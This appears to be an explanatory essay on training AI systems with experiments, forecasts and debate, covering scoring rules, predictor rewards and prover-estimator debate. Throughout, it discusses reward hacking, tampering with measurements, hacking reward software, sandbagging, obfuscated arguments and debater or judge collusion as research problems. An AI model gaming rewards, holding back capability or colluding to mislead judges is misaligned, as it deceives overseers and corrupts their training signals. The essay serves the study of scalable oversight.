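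### Which experiments to run

Testing claims at random gives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy, but most of the money goes to claims that matter little. Engineers can instead prioritize high-stakes claims. A $10,000 test is a small expense to avoid putting a bad filter into a $50 million training run, but it is worth little if the engineers would use the filter whatever the result.

Experimenters can also choose tests on which AIs disagree widely, since these give much more evidence about which forecaster to trust. Suppose one model gives a filter a 70% chance of working and another gives it 40%. If the filter works, the first model's Brier score is better by 0.27, and if it fails, the second model's is better by 0.33. If 70% is the right probability, the first model's expected lead is 0.3², or 0.09. If the second model's forecast had been 65%, the expected lead would be only 0.0025.

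Two models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and a developer who tests only the claims they disagree on will miss those mistakes. A model could also avoid being tested by copying the other model's forecast. The developer can limit both problems by testing some claims at random and dividing each tested claim's score by the probability that the claim would be chosen for testing.

The choice of experiment matters more for some problems than for others. In *Openhagen Worlds*, Lorup (2026) built simulated research puzzles with hidden answers and a scripted solver that always runs whichever experiment best separates the remaining explanations. When the solver instead ran every allowed experiment in a fixed order, it still solved at least 98% of the puzzles about telling mechanisms apart, but only between 2% and 28% of those about discovering a rule.

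### How well models predict results

An AI that could reliably predict the results of experiments would save engineers from running many of them. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models' predictions with 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. All the experiments came from papers published after March 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

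The larger difference between the experts and the models was in how well they knew which of their predictions to trust. The experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they considered least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' predictions, but not the models', to skip some experiments. *SciPredict* did not train any models, so it leaves open whether training with a proper scoring rule would make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy.

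Models do better on AI research when they can see earlier results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores. They measured each error relative to the typical change between earlier scores in the run. Predicting that the score would not change gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561.

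No forecaster could reach zero error, because the same experiment gives different results when repeated. To estimate this noise, the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each and found that even someone who knew the true average result would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that minimum. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

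Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much past results help a language model predict the results of new experiments. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings. The experiments had taken 171,862 hours of computing on H100 chips. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each proposed change would improve a system. In five of the settings, they compared its ranking of the proposals with the real ranking, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.506 without past results and 0.774 with past results from the same setting.

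In one of these settings, the researchers repeated the test with 13 models. The weakest model, when given past results, ranked the proposals slightly better than the strongest model did without them. Results from other settings also helped, but less, and they could mislead a simple statistical method that looked for similar past experiments. For one change to a training algorithm, the method predicted an improvement because similar changes had worked elsewhere. But the new setting already used that algorithm, and the change made the model worse.

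Better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus 5 picked three experiments out of 16, giving it past results from the same setting cut the average loss from missing the best one by 58%. Engineers with 16 candidate filters and money for three tests could use such a ranking to choose which filters to test. But a good ranking doesn't show that predictions given a 70% probability come true 70% of the time, and Wang and colleagues did not ask for probabilities.

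### Training on experimental results

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models on results that had already been published. They gathered 11,488 pairs of methods from public leaderboards and asked models which method in each pair had scored better. An answer counted only if the model gave it again when the order of the pair was reversed, so guessing would score 25%. After training on labelled examples, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The training pairs all came from language processing. On pairs from other fields, such as speech and chemistry, both models scored about 46%.

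The team also used reinforcement learning to train a model to explain its predictions. They rewarded it for giving the right answer and using the required layout. Partway through training, the model stopped writing reasoning but kept the layout, so it still received the full reward. When the researchers penalised short responses, it repeated the same few sentences. Its accuracy was still 72.7%.

After the model was first trained on 170 examples with reasoning drawn from published papers, one reinforcement learning method produced coherent explanations. Another produced superficial remarks, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. A reward for correct predictions does not reward good explanations, so an engineer who wants to know why a filter should work needs some other check.

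Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model on simulated laboratory work, where the truth of each case is known exactly because a program created it. Given a scientific claim, the original data and a budget, the model had to judge the claim, plan and run a replication, and give a final verdict. It earned a reward of 1 if its decisions followed from correct analyses, and 0 otherwise. After training on 384 cases, with eight attempts at each, its success rate on new cases rose from 22.1% to 72.1%.

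The skill carried over only weakly to a broader test of laboratory data analysis. The model's score on that test rose from 0.501 to 0.605, mainly because it finished more of its answers in the required format. On questions it answered both before and after training, its accuracy stayed at about 64%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a larger allowance for reasoning, scored 0.849. The result also comes from a single training run.

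### When a prediction replaces the experiment

Using real experiments instead of simulated ones can make training unaffordable. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose better ways of building small language models. They calculated that a typical training run would need 25,600 proposals, and that testing a single proposal could take 45 hours on a B200 chip. The run would cost over $16 million.

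They therefore had GPT-6 Sol predict the benefit of each proposal from a record of past experiments, and used its prediction as the reward. Every so often, they ran the proposals it rated highest and added the real results to the record. The project used 200 real experiments, including 100 to start the record.

The trained model, Qwen3.8-27B, did well when the researchers ran its proposals on new tasks. For conventional language models, the proposals reduced prediction error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.0065 for GPT-6 Sol's proposals. Before training, Qwen's proposals had made the models worse on average, and 39% of its proposals still made them worse after training.

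The real results were essential. When the record was never updated, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time at first, but 37% of the time by the end of a longer training run, which is worse than chance. With regular updates to the record, the figure was 61%.

The decline follows from what the training rewards. Lin and colleagues split the real benefit into two parts:

real benefit = predicted benefit + prediction error

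Training raises the predicted benefit of proposals without any information about the predictor's error, so it favours proposals that the predictor overrates. In one case, the predictor wrongly expected a change to a training algorithm to help. With the fixed record, the share of proposals containing that kind of change rose from 30% to 79%. In the main version, the researchers tested the change and added the bad result to the record, and the share fell to 8%.

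Replacing experiments with predictions also gives up the main advantage of Shulman's proposal, which is that experiments can reward good ideas that nobody expected to work. A predictor rewards only the ideas it recognises as good. Silver and Sutton made the same complaint about human raters who judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

Running the highest-rated proposals produced an average improvement of 0.017, compared with 0.011 from running the same number chosen at random. Training is about to reinforce the highest-rated proposals, so errors in their ratings do the most damage. But running only these proposals is unlikely to uncover a good idea that the predictor rates poorly.

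Random auditing could correct both overestimates and underestimates. Suppose the predictor predicts that a filter will cut the error rate by 3 percentage points, and the real figure is 1. With a one-in-ten chance of a test, the model would receive 3 if the filter isn't tested and 3 + 10 × (1 − 3) = −17 if it is. Its average reward is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−17) = 1, the real benefit. The average would be right however bad the predictor was, but large prediction errors would make the reward very noisy. Lin and colleagues did not use this correction, and relied on the predictor to learn from the added results.

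### Tampering with the measurement

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the picture looks good whatever is really happening.

A data filter could do something similar by letting copies of the test questions into the training data. The measured error rate would fall and the claim would settle as true, even though the model had not improved. A scoring rule does not prevent this, because the reward depends on the measurement, and a forecaster who expected the contamination would get its best score by predicting success. The blue banana test avoids the problem because the claim is only that a banana will appear on the screen, so any trick that puts one there makes the claim true.

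The usual defence against cheating is to keep the AI that makes the claim away from the test. In *TasteVal*, the model proposing experiments cannot see the test data or the experiment code, and monitors check the messages it sends and receives. An AI auditor looked for cheating afterwards, and the researchers confirmed each case by hand. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from four leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Across all the models, a third of the invalid submissions had trained on data reserved for checking progress. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit careful prompts and task design for the low rate of cheating, so other projects may see more of it.

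Separation also depends on computer security. Shulman told Patel that the software for training and monitoring an AI runs on computers that a capable AI might be able to hack. An AI that succeeded could change its own reward, whatever the experiment showed.

### Safe claims and irrelevant experiments

An AI that chooses its own claims can score well by choosing easy ones. Lower Brier scores are better, and an honest forecast of 99% has an expected score of 0.0099, compared with 0.21 for an honest forecast of 70%. The model would therefore score better by predicting that the filter will change the error rate by less than 50 percentage points than by making a more useful prediction it was less sure of.

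The engineers can choose the questions themselves, or reward the model for beating another forecast. If the other forecast is b and the model believes the probability is p, its expected lead in Brier score from reporting p is (p − b)². The expected lead is zero on a claim that both consider 99% likely, and 0.09 when the model believes 70% and the other forecast is 40%. The model still does best by reporting its true belief, provided it cannot influence the other forecast. But it could seek out obscure facts that the other forecaster has no reason to know, such as the exact size of a log file. For proposals, Lin and colleagues ranked repeats of earlier ideas below every valid new one and added a bonus for variety.

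An experiment can also settle a claim without settling the dispute behind it. Suppose some engineers object that the filter removes text in rare languages. A test of the average error rate could show a clear improvement and still miss that harm. If the model that proposed the filter also designs the test, it has a reason to leave those languages out.

Rewarding a model for right answers can teach it to skip the relevant experiment. Some of Lorup's puzzles asked about the joint effects of several causes, and answering them properly required changing the causes rather than just observing them. After he trained a model on successful attempts, the share of these questions that it answered without changing anything rose from 5 in 23 to 19 in 24. Such answers are right by luck 7% to 16% of the time, close to the model's success rate on these questions. Lorup recommends training only on successes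 that included the necessary experiment.

Many research questions lack an agreed measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of their tasks, two models used their experiments about half as efficiently. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. Both models built their own tests, but the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

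### Deliberate underperformance

An AI might hide what it can do (sandbagging). Shulman considers this possible but relatively unlikely when training directly rewards good results, because any attempt that happens to work better gets more reward and becomes more common. But training can reinforce only what the model sometimes does, so if it never proposes its best ideas, they will never be tested and rewarded.

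In forecasting, a model that reports 50% when its estimate is 70% raises its expected Brier loss by 0.04, so the reward discourages holding back. The engineers would still find holding back hard to spot, because a model that gives every filter the same average chance can be perfectly calibrated. Comparing the model with others that have the same records could show that it should be doing better, unless they are holding back too.

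### Noise and cost

When results vary from run to run, a single test can settle a claim wrongly. Suppose the claim is that the filter cuts the error rate by at least 2 points, the true cut is 2.5 points, and the measured cut varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. One test would wrongly reject the claim 31% of the time. Averaging four tests would reduce this to 16% and cost $40,000.

An honest forecaster must allow for this noise, because its reward depends on what the test shows. Even if it were certain that the filter meets the target, its best forecast for a single test would be 69%. In *TasteVal*, the strongest human experts measured the variation in their first experiment and ignored later improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

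Forecasts are much cheaper to train on than proposals, because one test can settle several forecasts about the same filter. Lin and colleagues' calculation has 3,200 groups of eight attempts, so testing every proposed filter at $10,000 each would cost $256 million. If each group instead contained eight forecasts about one filter, testing would cost $32 million, or $3.2 million if only one filter in ten were tested. Even preparing questions about experiments that others have already run is expensive. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000 and 7,380 hours of experts' time on their 405 questions.

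### Tests too dangerous to run

Some claims are too dangerous to test directly, such as whether an AI would seize control of a company's servers if given a real chance. Shulman acknowledges that an experiment is of little use if people cannot recover from a bad result. He suggests starting with weaker systems or restricted settings, such as the disconnected computer, and building up from there.

He also describes a way to test what an AI would do without giving it a real opportunity to misbehave. Researchers ask the AI what signs would convince it that an opportunity was real. They then look for how the AI represents those signs internally, and alter its internal activity so that it behaves as if it had seen them. If the AI then misbehaves, they have found a danger without putting anything at risk, but good behavior is harder to interpret because the alteration may not have convinced the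 AI that the opportunity was real.

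## Debate: two AIs argue before a judge

Many claims can't be tested with an experiment that a developer can afford or safely run. In debate, two AIs argue about a claim, a judge decides it, and the verdict determines the AIs' rewards. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for training AIs on questions too hard for people to answer unaided.

### The rules

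Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so if the winner receives 1, the loser receives −1.

The debaters usually give opposing answers, but they may give the same one, and neither has to defend a falsehood. The developer needs the full debate only during training. Afterwards, the model can give just its opening answer, and training should have taught it to choose one that would survive a challenge.

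Debate depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might never have thought of the passport, but can understand the objection once a debater raises it. The debate follows this one line of argument and skips the other merits of the two places. A debater that changes its answer, for example to Hawaii, loses.

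Researchers have tested this hope in trials with human and model judges. Mathematical results show what debate could achieve if the debaters played perfectly.

### Checking a long sum in ten rounds

Suppose a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,000, and one AI, the proposer, claims the sum is 50,007. The judge has no time to add up the list. The other AI, the critic, disputes the claim, so the proposer must state the sum of each half. The judge checks that the two figures add up to 50,007. The true sums of the halves are 24,800 and 25,200, so at least one of the proposer's figures is wrong. If the proposer gives 24,800 and 25,207, the critic picks the second half, and the proposer must split those 512 numbers in the same way.

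After ten rounds, one number is left. The proposer might have to claim that it is 45 when the number in the list is 38, and the judge can see that this is false. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A list of a million numbers would take twenty rounds. If the proposer had claimed the correct total of 50,000, it could have given correct figures throughout, and the critic would have had no error to pick.

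Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large limit. More generally, they show that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. One such problem is working out which player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. An AI arguing unopposed could convince the same judge only of answers that have a short proof.

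The result assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the sum example, the critic must know the true sum of every part of the list. This is easy with 1,024 numbers, but counting primes in the same way could be far beyond any real computer. Irving and colleagues therefore treat the result as an analogy. They also warn that training might alternate between honesty and lying. Two honest debaters could forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, and lying would start to win again.

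### Obfuscated arguments

A critic with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number is not prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer claims the number is prime, splits the possible factors into ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these sub-claims is false, but neither debater knows which.

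This is an obfuscated argument. If it breaks down into 1,024 final steps and only one is false, a critic that chooses its path at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false step. The judge cannot accept the critic's word that there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any long, correct argument. Here the critic could explain the quick test if the rules allowed it, but an expert's doubts often come from experience, which is harder to explain to a judge. Obfuscated arguments also arose in earlier debate experiments, so the problem is not limited to number theory.

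### Writing out every step

One solution is to make the proposer write out the whole argument in advance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the critic reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computing power than the reasoning itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge's work does not grow with the number of steps. In the prime number example, the proposer would have to write out a check of every possible factor, which it cannot do.

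The method also allows for steps on which people disagree. In the paper's example, the proposer reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes one study as flawed. It must also predict how likely a human rater is to agree, say 75%. If the critic objects, the developer puts the question to a group of raters, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

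If small errors in these probabilities can change the final answer by at most K times their size, the number of ratings needed rises with K². The proof guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. Even when K is 1, the constants in the proof require millions of ratings of the disputed step, so the proof is useful for showing how the number of ratings grows, but not for estimating how many a real debate would need.

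A more basic limit is that the proposer must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be too long for an AI to produce, even when its own reasoning was short.

### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

*Avoiding Obfuscation* introduces prover-estimator debate, which goes back to splitting claims but no longer requires the critic to find the error. The proposer becomes a prover, and the critic becomes an estimator, which only has to give reasonable probabilities.

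The estimator first states a probability p that the prover's claim is true. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few sub-claims. The estimator then gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another. A random draw from those probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, which in turn makes the main claim true (v = 1) or false (v = 0). The prover's reward for the round is

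weight × a × (v − p)

where a is 1 if the prover said "too low", −1 if it said "too high" and 0 if it said "about right". The estimator receives the same amount with the opposite sign. The prover then chooses a sub-claim, and the process repeats. In the last round, v is a human judgement instead of a random draw.

Suppose a false claim rests on four sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The estimator reports that exactly one is false, so it gives each sub-claim a 75% chance of being true and the main claim no chance. Suppose the prover then picks a sub-claim at random and argues that 75% is too low. When a person judges that sub-claim, the prover gains 0.25 if it is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. Its average reward, before weighting, is zero. The prover gains nothing by hiding the error, because it can't locate the error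 either. It also misses the small opening reward for matching the estimator's view, because the estimator gives its answer no chance.

An honest prover can also beat an estimator that wrongly doubts a true claim. The prover keeps choosing the sub-claim whose estimated probability is furthest from the truth. Eventually the estimator contradicts its own earlier probability, or a person contradicts the estimator. Later rounds carry more weight, so the prover's win in that round outweighs any earlier losses.

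The method can fail when an argument is fragile. Suppose a claim is true only if 100 sub-claims are all true. The estimator can treat exactly one of them as false, with each equally likely to be the false one. It then gives each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and the main claim no chance. If all 100 are in fact true, the estimator is off by only one percentage point on each sub-claim but completely wrong about the main claim. The proof therefore requires arguments to be stable. If each sub-claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. For the 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100. If the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

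If the prover has only fragile arguments for a true claim, the method rejects the claim. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but it makes the method less useful. The first version of the paper had an error in its definition of stability, and therefore in its main theorem. Three of the researchers later corrected the error.

The corrected theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists and needs little more computing power than the prover. But the proof builds this estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure in practice. Whether ordinary training would find such an estimator is an open question. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, that a prover could use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and a person who judges only the last sub-claim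 might not notice.

### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler method for the same kinds of problem. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If the critic shows that the argument is too fragile, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that sub-claim.

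For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't really support it, so checking one of the 66 at random would reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. If the proposer had said only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn it, and the critic could object that the argument is too fragile.

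The critic picks a sub-claim at random, using odds, sometimes uneven, that give it at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one. After d rounds of splitting, its chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so running about 190 debates would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each split produced 99 sub-claims, checking every sub-claim left after three rounds would take 970,299 judgements.

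This method gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better on such arguments if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

The saving is large only when arguments are robust. In the sum example, both halves must be right, so ρ is 2, and a critic that picks halves at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the error in ten rounds. The critic in that example wins in a single debate because it can work out which half is wrong.

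### Debating the data filter

Suppose two AIs debate the claim that the data filter will cut the error rate by at least two percentage points. The proposer says that the filter removes garbled text. The critic replies that it also removes computer code, which the model needs for some of the test questions. The judge can check both points by reading some of the removed text, and the debate may have revealed a problem that the judge would have missed. But if the filter removes a lot of garbled text and a little code, the result depends on how the model responds to training, which the judge can't learn by reading the text.

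Irving and colleagues make the same point that two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin came up heads or tails if nobody ever reveals how it landed. Debate helps a judge find and understand existing evidence, but here the decisive evidence does not exist until someone runs the test.

In principle, the AIs could debate the training run itself. The proposer would describe the model at the halfway point, the critic would pick the half that contains an error, and they would repeat this on that half until the judge had to rerun only one training step. This would save the judge work, but an honest debater would need to know what the model looks like at each of these points, which would normally mean paying for the $10,000 test.

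The training run would also have to use random numbers fixed in advance. Otherwise, a dishonest proposer could choose the random outcome that suited it at every step. Each step would look plausible, but the final result could be extremely unlikely.

### Ending the debate with a measurement

A debate can still make the claim less work to settle if it narrows the dispute to a smaller measurement. The proofs for doubly-efficient debate allow for this, because the final check can use a human judgement, a sensor reading or other real-world data.

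*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives a method for judging which of two existing models makes fewer errors by questioning two AIs, exactly one of which is honest. The user needs the correct answer to only one test question. The chosen model's error can be as close to the better model's as the user wants, though greater precision takes more communication with the AIs. With only one AI to question, the user would need the correct answers to almost all the possible test questions to do as well. For the data filter, this method would save the work of checking the models' answers, but not the larger work of training them.

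The debaters could also save on training by looking for a cheaper experiment. Suppose the proposer gives the filter a 70% chance of working and the critic gives it 40%. When the judge asks them to explain the difference, they find that they disagree only about whether the filter would help a much smaller model. Testing that would cost $500.

| | Proposer | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the filter helps the small model | 90% | 30% |
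| Chance that the full claim is true if it does | 75% | 75% |
| Chance that the full claim is true if it does not | 25% | 25% |
| Overall chance that the full claim is true | 70% | 40% |

The engineers then run the small test and reward each debater by how much better its Brier score is than the other's, which keeps the game zero-sum. The proposer's score is better by 0.48 if the filter helps, and the critic's is better by 0.72 if it doesn't. If the proposer's 90% is right, its expected lead is 0.36, the square of the 0.6 gap between the two forecasts. On the full claim, a correct 70% would give it an expected lead of only 0.09. The small test separates the two forecasters better and costs a twentieth as much.

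It does not fully settle the original claim, because even a good result would only bring both debaters to 75%. The engineers would then have to decide whether greater certainty was worth another $10,000. The debaters might also be wrong about something they agree on, such as how well results from small models carry over to large ones, so the engineers should still run the full test on some randomly chosen filters.

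The judge also has to decide beforehand whether the measurement fairly tests the claim. If the filter leaks test questions into the training data, both debaters score best by predicting an improvement, and neither gains by mentioning the leak, so the critic needs a separate reward for successful objections to the test. That reward gives debate an advantage over rewarding a single forecaster, which has no reason to report a leak it has already allowed for in its forecast.

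### Facts learned from data

Debate works best when an AI's advantage over people is reasoning it can lay out step by step. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the advantage more likely comes from facts about the world that the AI has learned and people have not.

The proposer's 70% might come from the results of earlier filters. If the proposer claims that 700 of 1,000 similar filters worked, the debaters can keep halving the records until they reach a single disputed result, as they did with the sum. But the 70% might instead reflect a pattern that the model learned in training and cannot put into words. Buhl and colleagues warn that judgements about which research ideas are promising may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument. A scoring rule avoids this problem because it rewards an accurate forecast whether or not the forecaster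 can explain it.

Lechner and colleagues also studied how debaters learn when they do not know the judge's standards and see only its verdicts, never the true answers. Rewarding the critic simply for winning can fail. Against a proposer with perfect arguments, the critic loses every round whatever it does, so a critic that plans for the worst case has no reason to prefer one strategy to another. In one constructed example, the critic may therefore settle on replies that never expose a false answer, and the proposer is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. If the critic's performance counts only in rounds it could have won, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes in total on average, however long the training lasts.

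Even with this improvement, debaters can learn less well when they oppose each other than when they cooperate. In another constructed example, opposed debaters can get half the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But the cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, and a developer who could rely on AIs to have that goal would need debate much less. So the example is better evidence that opposition slows learning than that developers should stop using opposed debaters.

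The judge's mistakes can do disproportionate harm. In ordinary learning of this kind, a learner can limit the effect of k wrong labels to about k extra mistakes in the long run. In debate, if the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to k × d. A judge that is usually right may therefore not be good enough for a hard subject.

### Collusion

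Two AIs might earn more by helping each other than by exposing each other's errors. The zero-sum reward is meant to prevent this, because no deal can raise both rewards at once. Even if the debaters trade favours across several debates, they can't both gain, since their total reward is still zero. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but saw that this would invite collusion. The judge has no independent way to measure honesty, so the debaters could agree on the same lie.

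A zero-sum reward may not stop debaters from colluding if they share a goal that matters more to them than winning. For example, if the debaters are two copies of a model that cares most about getting the engineers to adopt its filter, the critic may hold back its best objection. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) notes that the original debate proposal mentions the zero-sum reward but does not analyse the resulting game. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that debaters who say only true and relevant things can still pursue hidden aims, such as passing on information through the transcript.

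A critic that holds back loses reward, so training should discourage it from doing so. But as with sandbagging, training cannot reinforce an objection that the critic never raises. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the proposer and training the critic further. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the debaters were already playing as well as they could. However, a critic that kept holding back would produce the same result, and they say they know of no reliable way to rule this out.

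The judge could collude too. People cannot judge every debate in a large training run, so a model trained to predict their verdicts would do most of the judging, and it might favour one debater. A very capable debater might also hack the software that assigns the rewards, so that both debaters always win. Its opponent could win the debate by reporting the attempt, but would have no reason to if it expected the hack to succeed.

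Ending the debate with a measurement reduces what the AIs can gain by colluding with the judge, because their arguments cannot change a measured error rate. They could still agree to steer the judge towards a misleading test, so the engineers need to check the choice of test themselves and keep the AIs away from the equipment that runs it.

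## What experiments with debate have found

Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they already know, so they can check the judge's verdicts. They also put the judge at a disadvantage, since a judge that could answer the questions alone would not need a debate. The judge may be a weaker model than the debaters or lack information that they have. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a well-known test of the second kind, which uses short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. Only the debaters have read the story, but they can support their arguments with certified quotations from it. Each question has two possible answers, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

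Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed. In the standard version, the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy represents training on human approval, where the rater hears only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in earlier experiments were less accurate under this version of consultancy than under debate. Many of the human judges' errors happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

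### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Standard consultancy is easy to beat because half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer, so a judge that always believes the consultant will be right only 50% of the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that beating consultancy shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time.

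In open consultancy, researchers instead let the consultant choose its own answer. The result then depends on how honest current models already are. On a sample of school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer over 90% of the time, so a judge that believed everything it said would have been just as accurate without checking anything.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Their agent score difference is

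log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that one. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is 0.29, so honesty pays better. If the judge believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, however accurate the verdicts happen to be.

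In a trial on 100 maths problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Consultancy gave it a smaller advantage than having the judge decide without hearing any arguments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The trial used only one judge and few problems, so it is more useful for illustrating the measure than for ranking the methods.

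### When a critic helps a judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped both human and model judges who could not see the source text. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains or none when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. So some of the gains in the first study probably came from debaters passing on evidence rather than from critics exposing errors.

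In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem. A proposer writes a solution and argues for it, and a critic agrees or disagrees. Each speaks once more, and then the judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends the same solution without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must work out the rule that transforms one grid of colours into another.

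They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which penalises a judge that approves everything. Suppose a judge rules on 100 claims about data filters, of which 70 are true and 30 are false. The F1 score for the true claims is

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the F1 score for the true claims, a hit is a true claim the judge accepts, a false alarm is a false claim it accepts, and a miss is a true claim it rejects. The F1 score for the false claims works the same way, with a hit being a false claim the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

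If 70 of 100 claims are true, a judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate. Its F1 score is 0.82 on true claims and 0 on false ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the true claims and rejects 20 of the false ones is 80% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.76. That is 10 points higher in accuracy and 35 points higher in macro-F1, so a gain in macro-F1 can be much larger than the gain in accuracy.

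Debate helped on three of the five pairs of models:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Macro-F1 gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
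| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two smallest changes were not statistically significant. On the other three pairs, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement in training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the reasoning that led to it. On the code tasks, a second consultant did not help the judge as much as a critic did, so the gain did not come simply from extra computing power.

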